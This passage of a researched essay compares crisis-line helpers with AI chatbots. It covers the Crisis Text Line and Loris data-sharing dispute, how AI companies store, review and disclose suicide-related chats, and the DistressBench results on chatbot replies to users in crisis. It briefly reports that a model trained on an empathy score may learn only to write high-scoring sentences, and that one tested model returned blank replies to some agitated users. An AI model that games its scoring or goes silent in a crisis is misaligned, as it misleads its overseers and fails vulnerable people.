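Sharma and colleagues' TalkLife study was a controlled trial, but it had no real recipients. Koko never published a controlled trial of how its real recipients fared afterwards.

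### Preparing a helper and preparing a model

A company can train a model on far more cases than any volunteer will see, and test it much more thoroughly. In *The Impact of Caller Gender on Telephone Crisis-Helpline Workers' Interpretation of Suicidality* (2018), Hunt, Wilson and colleagues gave 133 Australian helpers the same description of a distressed caller, named Jack in one version and Jill in the other. Although the helpers' training had told them to set aside assumptions about who is at risk, the results suggested that the caller's gender could sometimes affect how they intended to respond. A company could repeat this test on a model with thousands of descriptions, also varying the caller's age, dialect or nationality.

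More practice helps only if the feedback rewards the right thing. In Louie and colleagues' study, novices who practised without feedback got worse at empathy. A model trained to raise its score on an empathy measure may learn only to write sentences that score well. Crisis lines have not solved this problem either, because they can recognise a warm, thorough call but rarely find out whether the caller was alive a month later.

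Mishara's study applies more directly to AI systems. It found a large gap between what centres told helpers to do and what helpers did, which became clear only when researchers listened to real calls. A company's written policy on suicidal users is similarly weak evidence of what its chatbot does in a long conversation. Scores on prepared test prompts are better evidence, but those prompts leave out much of what real users write.

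The supervision that crisis line volunteers get is hard to reproduce for chatbots. A Crisis Text Line supervisor can read a conversation as it happens and take part in it, and even the mentor in Aberdeen could pass a note. A chatbot usually has no such person, and a company could not provide one for every conversation. Software can monitor the chatbot instead, but if it comes from the same developer and was trained on similar data, it may have the same blind spots. A human supervisor can also ask volunteers why they said something and send them home if they are too tired.

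A fault in an AI model can also reach more people than the same fault in one human helper. If 100 helpers take ten calls each and one of them never asks about suicide, ten callers are not asked, whereas a single model with the same habit would fail to ask in all 1,000 conversations. Having many helpers protects callers only partly, because people who share a training course or a workplace can share its faults. Mishara's team found that helpers at 14 centres, taken together, did not ask about suicide on half their calls.

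A company can correct its model for every user at once, while the Lifeline needed most of 2007 to phase in its new standards. But any new fault the correction causes would also reach everyone at once. Crisis lines introduce new helpers a few at a time, under a mentor. A company can do something similar by releasing a change to a small share of users and checking the results before releasing it more widely.

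Experience may be the hardest part of a helper's training to reproduce in an AI system. A helper with 140 hours on the phones has learned from callers without keeping a record of what they said. A model's weights do not change as it talks to people, so the company usually has to store the conversations and train on them if the model is to learn from them. The people who wrote the messages may never have agreed to this secondary use.

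## The Crisis Text Line and Loris case

Crisis Text Line shared de-identified conversations with Loris, a customer service software company it had helped to found. The dispute over this secondary use has an unusually full public record. The charity ended the arrangement on 31 January 2022, three days after the news site Politico reported on it. By then it had used callers' conversations for other purposes for years, and some of those uses are open to the same objections.

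### From storing conversations to ranking the queue

The fullest account of the board's reasoning comes from danah boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. boyd, a Microsoft researcher who studies technology and young people, was a founding member of the charity's board. She voted for the decisions she describes, so her account is partly a defence, but she also admits mistakes.

The charity had to store conversations to run the service, because a caller might reply hours or days later and a different helper might have to take over. The board decided that callers could delete their data at any time by texting a codeword. Helpers learned to explain this option, but callers found out about it only if they asked or read the terms of service.

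The charity also used the conversations to improve its training. boyd thought this was ethical even without callers' explicit consent, and that not doing it would be unethical because later callers would get worse help.

She reasoned similarly about the software that ranks the queue by risk when the line is busy. The charity uses past conversations to improve this ranking. boyd writes that time matters a great deal to someone in the middle of a suicide attempt, even if answering people in order might seem fair. She acknowledges that the signs in a first message can be unreliable or biased. If the software missed the way one group tends to write about suicide, people in that group would wait longer whenever the service was busy, with no way of knowing why.

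boyd drew the line at letting software hold the conversations. When the idea came up at a board meeting she opposed it, and the board agreed.

Outside researchers also wanted access to the conversations. boyd had generally opposed research on people's private data without their consent, but she accepted it here because the findings might help callers. The charity vetted each proposal, gave researchers limited access to scrubbed data, and required them by contract not to re-identify anyone.

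### How Loris began

Volunteers kept telling the board that their training also helped them at work and at home. Nancy Lublin, the founder and chief executive, proposed selling similar training to companies. The board worried that this would distract the charity from its main work, so it let her start a separate company. The charity kept a large stake and the right to a seat on the company's board.

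Crisis Text Line's *Consolidated Financial Statements with Supplementary Information* (2020) give the details. The charity acquired its shares on 9 January 2018. Loris's purpose was to use the charity's de-escalation techniques and training experience to develop "real-time training software for customer service agents". At the end of 2018, its shares were divided as follows:

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the total | Price of the shares |
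|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | 5,300,000 | 62% | $53 |
| Nancy Lublin | 700,000 | 8% | $7 |
| Investors with preferred shares | 2,500,000 | 29% | $2,000,000 |

The investors paid 80 cents a share. At that price, the charity's shares would have been worth $4.24 million and Lublin's $560,000. The real values were probably lower, because the investors bought preferred shares, which usually carry extra rights.

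boyd says the board refused every offer to buy its data. But the charity got most of a company for $53, presumably because it contributed its name, its methods and access to its conversations. That is not a sale of data, but it comes close to being paid for access.

The charity soon lost its majority stake in Loris. Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements with Supplementary Information* (2020), which cover 2019, describe a stake of no more than 50% that gave the charity "significant influence, but not control". According to Politico, Loris had also promised to share some of its revenue with the charity.

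Lublin ran both organisations for a time. Tax filings on ProPublica's *Crisis Text Line Inc* page show that in 2018 the charity paid her $135,000 and a related organisation paid her $111,539. That organisation was almost certainly Loris, since the charity's only other subsidiary was inactive. She had a conflict of interest because she led the charity that held the conversations and owned part of the company that wanted to use them.

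Crisis Text Line's board wrote an agreement for Loris like the one for researchers. It allowed controlled access to scrubbed data for building training models, rather than full access to the organization's systems. Politico found that callers had to accept this sharing before they could talk to a helper, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*.

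In 2016 the charity promised on its website that it "will NEVER share data", and it deleted those words the following year, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* (2022). It is unclear whether Loris received conversations from people who had texted while the promise was still on the site.

### The campaign and the end of sharing

Tim Reierson, a volunteer at the charity, objected to the arrangement in August 2021. Reierson's petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics* (2021), gives Reierson's side of what followed. The charity warned Reierson to stop or face dismissal, and within hours of trying to share a paper in the volunteers' discussion space, Reierson could no longer log in. In an email replying to an open letter, boyd wrote, by Reierson's account, that the board had already considered the issue and that the campaign could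 cause harm.

The petition, which Reierson started that September, asked the charity to phase out making money from crisis conversations. It also asked for a space where volunteers and staff could discuss the matter safely, and for a public code of data ethics written with help from volunteers, staff and people who had been through a crisis themselves. Reierson still urged people to support and use the service.

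Politico published its investigation on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line accused Politico of cherry-picking and leaving out information about the charity's privacy policies. It also pointed out that its relationship with Loris had always been public and said it shared no personally identifiable information.

On Monday 31 January, Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner, wrote to the charity asking it to end the arrangement "to preserve the integrity of mental health hotlines". The FCC helps to administer the national Lifeline, which is separate from Crisis Text Line, and Carr's letter was a request, not an order. The charity agreed to end the arrangement that evening.

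Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) announced a plain summary at the top of the terms of service and an end to data sharing with Loris. The organization also promised to test better ways of asking for consent. Reierson called the concessions a positive step but "not nearly enough" and kept the petition open.

According to the same statement, Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. boyd adds that after Lublin left as chief executive in June 2020, the board froze the agreement and planned to reconsider it in 2022. Staff had brought the board grave concerns about the organisation that June, and boyd chose to deal with those first. If both accounts are right, Loris had already stopped accessing data before the outcry, which ended an agreement that the board could have restarted.

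News of the freeze apparently did not reach everyone who would have cared about it. More than a year later, Reierson's petition still described the licensing as current. Announcing the freeze in 2020 would have done the charity little harm and might have spared it some of the anger.

### What Loris kept

The charity said it had asked Loris to delete the conversation data, but it did not say that Loris had agreed. Later announcements about Loris do not mention the matter, so it is unknown whether Loris deleted the data.

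Even deleting all the data might not have removed its influence on Loris's products. A company can delete the conversations it used to train a model and keep the model, whose behavior stays the same. The charity's request covered "the data it has received" and did not mention models. Vice noted at the time that nobody had commented on whether Loris would keep selling products already built with callers' data.

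Contentsquare, a company that analyses how people use websites and apps, agreed to buy Loris in July 2025 and announced in October that it had completed the purchase (Contentsquare, 2025). In the announcement, it described "proprietary AI models" that Loris had proven on more than half a billion interactions, but did not mention crisis conversations. After seven years in business, Loris had probably replaced its first models, and the later ones presumably learned mostly from customer service. But the announcement does not rule out that some part of them came from Crisis Text Line.

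It is also unclear whether the charity made any money from the sale. CDP Institute's *Contentsquare Buys Conversation Analytics Vendor Loris AI* reports that the companies did not announce a price, though Loris had raised $19 million from investors. The charity's balance sheets from 2022 on do not list a stake in Loris. The charity may have given up its shares, or it may have counted them among its other assets, since they were on the books at only $53.

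### Could anyone identify the callers?

The charity's main defence was that it had de-identified the conversations. Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* describes software that removes identifying details. It also cites a paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that drew principles for ethical data sharing from the charity's practices.

Removing names and numbers from a conversation is much easier than removing the parts of a story that identify someone. Suppose a texter writes that she is the only girl on her school's wrestling team and that her brother died in a fire last month. Her classmates would recognize her even if every name were removed. Software could delete such details too, but the conversation would then be less useful for studying how helpers calm people down.

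boyd, who works on privacy, did not claim that scrubbing was perfect. She writes that the charity limited researchers' access and put them under contract because re-identification might still be possible. That was a sensible precaution, but it means that callers' privacy depended partly on Loris keeping its word. The experts who spoke to Politico doubted that anyone could make such data truly unrecognisable, which is a reason to worry about the risk and not evidence that anyone had identified a caller.

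The charity also cited a 2018 letter to the FCC in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, called the charity "a model steward of personal data". In a post titled *The Verge*, EPIC (2022) objected that the letter was based on a discussion of data sharing with academics. EPIC had not done a technical review, and the charity had never told it about the transfer to Loris. The praise therefore could not support the commercial arrangement and was weak evidence even about the scrubbing.

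De-identification also makes it harder for texters to withdraw their data later. Once a de-identified copy has left the charity, the company holding it may have no way to find and delete one person's conversation, so a texter who then sends the deletion codeword might remove only the original.

### Had the callers agreed?

The terms of service disclosed the sharing, and the charity was right that it had not hidden Loris. But boyd herself writes that accepting terms of service "is not consent" and that nobody in a crisis reads them. A person who is thinking about suicide and wants to talk to someone now is in a poor position to weigh a data agreement, and refusing it would have meant going without the conversation.

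She defends the charity's other practices by arguing that consent sometimes has to be overridden. For instance, she supports sending emergency services to a caller whose life is in immediate danger, even if the caller has not agreed. Even if her argument justifies that policy, it does not extend to Loris. The case for dispatch without consent is that waiting could kill the caller, and no lives depended on a customer service company acting without permission.

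The charity could have asked for consent a week after the conversation, in a message explaining in two sentences how the data would be used, and left the data out unless the person said yes. Some people would not want a reminder, and a message could cause trouble if a parent or partner saw it. Fewer people would agree, and those who did might differ from the rest, making the data less representative. These drawbacks matter for research on suicide, but much less for customer service software, which can be built without conversations with suicidal people.

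The same objection applies to ranking the queue, since callers also agreed to that only through the terms. But asking each person first would slow a system meant to reach people quickly, and people who refused would still benefit from the conversations of those who accepted. A clear notice may be the most a crisis line can offer here. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) now opens with a short summary and includes "triaging" in a section heading.

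### Who stood to gain?

The charity needed money, and boyd writes that some board members saw Loris as a way to reduce its financial risk. If the company did well, the charity could collect dividends or sell its shares. Other sources of funding had problems. Billing insurers would have failed the many texters without insurance, and boyd believed that insurers really wanted the data. Large technology companies relied on the line to help people in crisis but paid too little towards the cost, and sometimes nothing, as if sending more people to the line were a contribution in itself. AI companies put crisis lines in the same position when they refer users to them without helping to fund the service.

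The worry about money appears to have been justified. Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements* (2022) show $49.1 million in donations for 2020, but one donor provided 62% of the charity's total income that year. In 2021 income fell to $9.9 million while spending rose to $31.8 million. The charity lost another $19.3 million in 2022 (Crisis Text Line, 2024).

Crisis Text Line's accounts for 2019 and 2020 list no separate income from Loris and value the charity's stake in the company at $53 in both years. Even at the price investors paid in 2018, all the charity's shares would have covered less than four months of its spending that year. The charity could reasonably hope that Loris would grow, but its users bore the privacy risk from the beginning for income that might never come.

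Government grants brought the charity far more money. Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements* (2025) record $22.1 million in grants for 2024, more than half of its income. It also earned $3.6 million from contracts that give organisations access to a data dashboard, and $500,000 from licensing its own materials. The 2018 accounts describe a dashboard of statistics that customers could filter. So the charity still makes money from what callers tell it. But selling statistics exposes callers much less than handing over conversations, and no outside shareholders receive a share of the income.

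Many critics objected most to the private profit. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Politico that using the data to help other people "is one thing", but that commercialising it crossed an ethical line for a nonprofit. This objection would have been weaker if all of Loris's profit had gone to the crisis line, but Lublin and the investors owned more than a third of the company even at the start.

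### Did the use help callers?

boyd says she did not vote for Loris because of the money. She hoped that if a company could teach many more people the skills that helpers learn, fewer people might end up needing a crisis line. The charity made a similar argument in public, that the software would spread empathy.

This is possible, but the software would have to make customer service agents kinder, the kindness would have to matter to customers after the call, and the effect would have to be large enough to prevent some crises. Neither boyd nor the charity offers evidence for any of these steps. A customer who gets a gentler reply about a late delivery is better off, but few people become suicidal over how a company handled a complaint.

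Loris also had commercial aims. Vice quotes its website as offering software to "boost empathy AND bottom line". By 2025 Loris was telling businesses it could show them what drove "churn or loyalty", meaning why customers leave or stay. A company can make money from that information without anyone becoming more empathetic.

boyd now thinks that she was wrong. "Knowing what I know now, I would not have," she writes of her vote. She does not say which fact or argument changed her mind, and she continues to defend the ranking, the training and the research. That position is consistent if her objection is to the company and its purpose. It is harder to maintain if her objection is to the lack of consent, because callers had not meaningfully agreed to the other uses either.

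### Separating the four questions

People who argued about Loris often treated privacy, consent, profit and benefit to callers as one issue. The charity's uses of conversations come out differently on each:

| Use | Risk that someone identifies the caller | Caller's agreement | Who gains financially | Benefit to callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors reviewing helpers' work | Low; the conversation stays in the charity | Most callers would probably expect it | Nobody directly | Direct |
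| Ranking the queue | Low; the conversation stays in the charity | Only through the terms | Nobody directly | Likely, if the ranking is accurate |
| Outside research | Some, despite scrubbing and contracts | Only through the terms | Usually nobody directly | Depends on the study |
| Loris's software | Some, despite scrubbing and contracts | Only through the terms | Lublin and investors, and perhaps the charity | Remote and untested |

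The strong reaction to Loris in particular makes most sense as a reaction to who profited and how little callers got in return. If people cared only about consent, they should object about as strongly to the ranking and the research. If they cared only about re-identification, they should worry as much about a university as about a company with the same access.

The charity's reply was mostly about scrubbing personal details from the data and disclosing its use. Better scrubbing would have lowered the risk of exposure without making the use any more helpful to texters. A clearer notice would not have changed who owned shares in Loris. Even if the charity had owned all of Loris, it would still have been asking people in a crisis to accept a use of their words that had almost nothing to do with why they texted.

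The order of the questions matters too, and the benefit to callers should come first. If a use does little for them, a service can reject it without working out how well it can anonymize the data or how to word the consent. A use that could save lives, such as finding the person in most danger in a long queue, justifies much more effort on both. An AI company deciding whether to train on conversations about suicide could also start with the benefit to users, though it would have to judge that separately from the benefit to its own products.

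Nobody has measured whether the scandal kept people from texting. Donations to the charity were slightly higher in 2022 than in 2021, but they don't measure how many people used the service. Crisis Text Line (2026) counts more than 12 million US conversations since 2013, which shows that many people still use it, but that total leaves out anyone who decided not to text after reading about Loris.

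## Rules and practice for keeping and using distress conversations

AI companies store conversations about suicide on a scale that no crisis line has reached. OpenAI's 2025 figures imply that about 1.2 million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. At that rate, they would produce as many conversations in about three months as Crisis Text Line has had on all subjects since 2013. The companies set most of the rules for these records themselves.

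Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to die, then deletes the conversation the next morning. Who reads it and how long the company keeps it depend on which chatbot she used, her settings, and whether software flagged what she wrote.

### Storage and deletion

If she had left the conversation in ChatGPT, OpenAI would have kept it indefinitely. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, except those it must keep for security or legal reasons and those it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for its chatbot, Claude. Google deletes conversations with its Gemini chatbot after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Terms.Law, a legal information site, found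 no fixed period in the policy of Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters.

| | OpenAI (August to November 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google (June to August 2026) | Character.AI (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User does nothing | Kept until deleted | Kept as long as "reasonably necessary" | 18 months by default | No fixed period |
| User deletes the chat | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Removed, unless a reviewer has read it | Removed on request, with exceptions |
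| Flagged or reviewed | May keep longer for safety or security | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years | May keep longer for security |
| Training | Unless the user opts out | Unless the user opts out; flagged chats regardless | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Yes |

Most deletion requests seem to succeed. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 "in whole or in part". The report does not separate complete deletions from partial ones.

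Deleting a chat does not undo training that has already used it, a problem the Loris case also raised. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, but the chat still influences finished models and training runs already under way.

### What a safety flag changes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use software to scan conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a mixture of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. Trained staff then assess what the software flags, looking at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, so a flag on one message can lead a stranger to read much more than that message.

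If software flags a chat as breaking Anthropic's usage policy, the company may keep it much longer than it otherwise would, storing the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. Anthropic also uses chats flagged for safety review to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. The clause allowing this use appears in the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The clause lists its purposes as detecting harmful content, enforcing Anthropic's policies and doing safety research.

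Telling Claude about suicidal thoughts presumably breaks no rule, so it should not trigger the longer retention periods by itself. But a suicidal person may also ask for dangerous information, which could trigger them, and the software will sometimes wrongly flag an innocent chat. Records of the users in most danger may therefore be kept the longest. A mistaken score could also be kept for five years after the text that would show the mistake is deleted.

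Google keeps a chat longer if a human reviewer has read it, for up to three years even if the user deletes it. Google disconnects the chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, but this does not remove identifying details from the chat itself.

A private mode only partly protects the user. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days. Neither company trains on them, but Google's reviewers may read them to protect users and the public.

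OpenAI tells consumers that authorised staff and contractors may read their chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. These reasons do not clearly include checking whether a user is in danger, although OpenAI has people do this before it alerts a parent. OpenAI may count such checks as investigating abuse, but few users would guess that.

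Google warns users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Character.AI's policy of May 2026, also recorded by ConductAtlas, asks users not to include "any sensitive personal information". Someone in a crisis cannot follow this advice and still get help, although it is reasonable for someone planning a holiday.

### Training and advertising

Anthropic used to train on users' conversations only if they opted in, but now does so unless they opt out, as Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* dates the change to 8 October 2025. If a user leaves training on, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of their conversations for up to five years.

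The default matters a great deal for distress conversations because people choose their settings when they open an account or dismiss a notice, perhaps months before they write anything about suicide. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of the policies of romantic AI platforms, cites research in which users disclosed more and worried less about privacy as they grew attached to an AI partner, but remained wary of surveillance by the company. The settings such a person chose on the first day are poor evidence of what they would accept later.

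Conversations can also affect which ads people see. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, the company uses past chats to choose ads for people on its free and cheapest plans if they consent. If people see generic ads instead, OpenAI still chooses them based partly on the current chat. When OpenAI announced ads in January 2026, it said it would keep them away from conversations about mental health. However, the policy's passage on ads does not rule out using a conversation about despair to choose an ad for a later chat about something else, such as a recipe.

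OpenAI does not sell the data or share conversations with advertisers, so its practice differs from what Crisis Text Line did with Loris. Claude has no ads. Google does not use Gemini chats to choose ads and promises to tell users if that changes.

### Police and courts

OpenAI publishes how often governments ask it for user data. Governments may ask for "non-content" data, such as the name or payment record on an account, or for the conversations themselves. In an emergency request, a law enforcement agency asks for data to prevent a death or serious injury.

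| Requests received (requests where OpenAI disclosed data) | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July to December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's report for late 2024. A year later, OpenAI disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests. It does not say whether it refused the other nine, found no matching account or doubted that there was an emergency. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for 2026 but not the number of disclosures.

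These figures are not comparable with crisis lines' dispatch counts. They cover only requests that come to OpenAI from outside, not cases in which the company itself contacts the police, and they combine suicide with every other danger to life. Even so, emergency requests nearly tripled from one half-year to the next, which suggests that police increasingly see chatbot records as a source of information.

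The companies' terms leave them considerable discretion. OpenAI's policy, in force since January 2026, allows disclosure without a court's involvement if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Anthropic's July 2026 wording is broader and includes preventing serious harm to property.

Conversations can also be disclosed in private lawsuits. In a custody dispute, a husband's lawyer might seek his wife's messages about suicide from the AI company, and could also demand them from her directly. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data in a civil case, where notice is legally possible and appropriate.

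A court can override a company's promise to delete chats, even for users who have nothing to do with the case. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally delete. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free and most paid consumer accounts but not Enterprise or Edu. If the woman in Ohio had deleted her conversation that June, OpenAI would have had to keep it.

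OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users. Its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it was still storing some data from April to September under tight access limits. The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations' lawyers 20 million de-identified conversations, and a judge upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI has estimated that one in 2,000 messages touches on suicide. If the same share of these conversations did, that would be 10,000 conversations.

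### The argument over privilege

During the dispute, OpenAI's chief executive called for a new "AI privilege", according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations, such as those with a lawyer, out of court. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), reasoning that patients will not speak openly if a court might later hear what they said.

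That reasoning applies to anyone who confides in a chatbot. But a therapist has a professional duty of confidentiality and a licence they can lose, while a chatbot company may let its staff read conversations and may use them to train its models. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York refused to apply attorney–client privilege to a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's terms allowed it to disclose user data. A claim to therapist privilege could fail for the same reason.

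Privilege could also protect the company instead of the user. If a user died after a long conversation with a chatbot, the company might have more to hide than the user did. A privilege that belonged to the user, and to the family after the user's death, would avoid this problem. The company could still read the conversation, train on it or call the police.

### Which law applies

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers insurers, health providers that bill electronically and the contractors that handle data for them. Most consumer chatbots and many crisis lines fall outside it because they do not bill for treatment, though a 988 centre inside a hospital may be covered. A statement about suicide may therefore have strong legal protection in a hospital's system but very little in a consumer app.

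The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, fills part of the gap. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of promising to keep health data private and then giving email addresses, IP addresses and information from health questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC treated even the email addresses as health information, because being on BetterHelp's list revealed that a person had sought therapy.

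Crisis lines have made a similar mistake. In 2023, the US news organisation The Markup tested the websites of 186 local crisis centres in the 988 network and found a Facebook tracking tool on more than 30. Some of the sites notified Facebook when a visitor tapped the button to call for help. This did not reveal what anyone said on the phone, but it could reveal who was trying to call, even if the centre guarded its call records carefully. The centres may not have realised what the tool sent, since many organisations install it just to measure their advertising.

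The FTC's powers work best against companies that break their promises. Replika, a companion app, advertises that conversations are "private and not shared with any third parties", which is a specific promise the FTC can enforce. A company that openly reserves the right to use distress conversations is harder to accuse of deception, though the FTC can also act against practices it considers unfair.

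State laws go further, to varying degrees. Washington's health data law, in force since 2024, covers information about a person's mental health even when no doctor holds it. In January 2026, Anthropic added a policy for states with such laws, but applies it to people who connect health apps to Claude, although someone who types that she wants to die has revealed at least as much about her health. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots restricts the sale and sharing of what users write, but a general chatbot may fall outside its definition. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have made, without including users' personal details.

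European law is stricter on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids using health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The exception for saving a life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which resembles the Samaritans' rule on calling an ambulance. European users can also demand that their data be erased, and Replika promises in its *GDPR Compliance Right to Erasure* to respond within a month. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million, partly because the company lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data.

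Google justifies training on chats in Europe by its "legitimate interests", and OpenAI did the same in the June 2026 version of its policy. Legitimate interests can justify many uses of ordinary personal data but are not among the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing health data. A message about suicidal thoughts seems hard to exclude from that ban, particularly once a company's own software has classified it as one, though the companies might argue that they are not trying to learn about anyone's health.

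### Five ways to limit the harm

A ban on commercial secondary use has the strongest case. It would have stopped both BetterHelp's data sharing and the Loris arrangement, and no suicidal person loses help if a company can't use her words to choose ads. Training is harder to regulate because a company may use the same conversations to make a model both safer for distressed users and more attractive to customers. A ban could first cover advertising, sale and unrelated products, and leave training to a separate rule. It would not affect police requests or court orders.

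Training AI on distress conversations would be easier to justify if users consented after the crisis, and Crisis Text Line could also have sought consent then. But asking only the users whom software had marked as suicidal would reveal that to them, and many of them would not have been suicidal. AI companies could avoid this by asking every user one separate question about health conversations and leaving training on those conversations off until the user says yes.

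Short retention is the only one of these measures that also limits what courts and hackers can obtain. If 1.2 million people a week each have one conversation about suicide and no user deletes any early, a company holds about 5 million of these conversations at any time if it keeps them for 30 days, and about 94 million if it keeps them for 18 months. But some people need the record later. A bereaved family may want to know what a chatbot wrote, and automatic deletion could destroy the evidence before they ask. A company could let users save their own copies, and could itself preserve a user's conversations when someone reports that the user has died.

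The strongest objection to short retention comes from safety research. Researchers had to listen to real calls to discover that helpers were not asking about suicide, and a company that deletes everything quickly may miss similar faults. Some dangers also become visible only over many conversations. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required the company, for safety reasons, to keep all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers.

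This is a good argument for keeping some records, but not for keeping all of them for years. If a fault affects 1% of distress conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. To have the same chance of finding a fault that affects one in 10,000 takes a sample of about 30,000, which is 2.5% of a week's such conversations at ChatGPT's estimated scale. Investigating the causes of a rare fault takes more examples than finding it, and detecting a dangerous pattern across months would take longer records, but researchers could ask for those separately.

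Companies can also scan conversations without letting staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system for business customers in which software looks for patterns across conversations and gives OpenAI only the type and severity of a risk. The customer keeps the text or its encryption key. A crisis service built on OpenAI's models might use this system and have its own staff check the alerts. With a consumer chatbot, though, nobody could read the conversation to catch a false alarm.

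Research access under ethics review would let outsiders study the sample and publish what they find. The charity's contracts with researchers offered some protection, but an ethics committee can also reject a study or require consent. The rules for such research can be detailed. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (2020), Nock, Kleiman and colleagues surveyed experts, including people who had been suicidal themselves, about studies that follow people at risk through their phones. The experts agreed on ten things to tell participants before they consent. Nearly all thought that researchers should check the data at least every weekday and respond to signs of imminent risk within 24 hours, but they split evenly on whether to call 911.

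Those rules assume that participants signed up for a study, which chatbot users have not done. A study of old conversations comes too late to help the people in them, so it needs a different justification from a study that monitors people live. An ethics committee might accept research without individual consent if the sample is small, the researchers cannot copy the conversations and the results could prevent deaths. It should be much less willing to accept the same access for product development.

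These rules help only if users can tell whether a company follows them. EPIC praised Crisis Text Line without a technical review, and praise of that kind is not evidence that a company follows its rules. An outside auditor could hold test conversations, delete them and look for surviving copies after 30 days. OpenAI says it logs who has read users' chats, so the auditor could also check whether the reasons staff gave for reading them match the reasons the company lists for consumers. An audit would not improve a bad rule, because a company could sell users' data and still pass if it sold only what it had told them it would.

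## Tests of how chatbots respond to users at risk

Chatbots released in 2026 seldom encourage suicide when a user is plainly in crisis. But in recent tests, many replies were kind and harmless yet left out practical steps that clinicians wanted to see. How serious this looks depends on each test's criteria for a good reply, and few of the tests use criteria that exactly match what a crisis line expects of a helper.

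### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models from ten companies on 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers.

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, they approved a list of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. An AI model drafted most of these lists, but the clinicians reworded nearly nine in ten of its items and added many of their own. Three AI judges marked each item as met or missed. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges' marks matched those of three clinicians somewhat more closely than the clinicians' marks matched one another.

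| What the items covered | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to the right help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Giving steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

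The last row is less meaningful than it seems because the drafting software included an item like this in every list it generated, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it.

Overall, the median model met 71.4% of the weighted items. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, but a second panel of AI judges also ranked Muse Spark first. Its long replies probably explain part of its lead, and it fell to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length.

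The study's main finding is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item on recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item on sources of help. But when Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these conversations, they found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, though often a vague or incomplete one. In 18% the final reply offered no such route, and in 5.5% no reply did. If every conversation that met all the items on sources of help contained a referral, then models offered no route to a person in about 2% of the crises they recognised.

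Replies were hardly better when the danger was greater. Models met 70.0% of the weighted items when a user was planning suicide or self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on such a plan. One model returned no text in about a third of the conversations where a user became increasingly agitated, but in under 1% of those about planning a suicide. A test that checked only for harmful content would have passed these blank replies.

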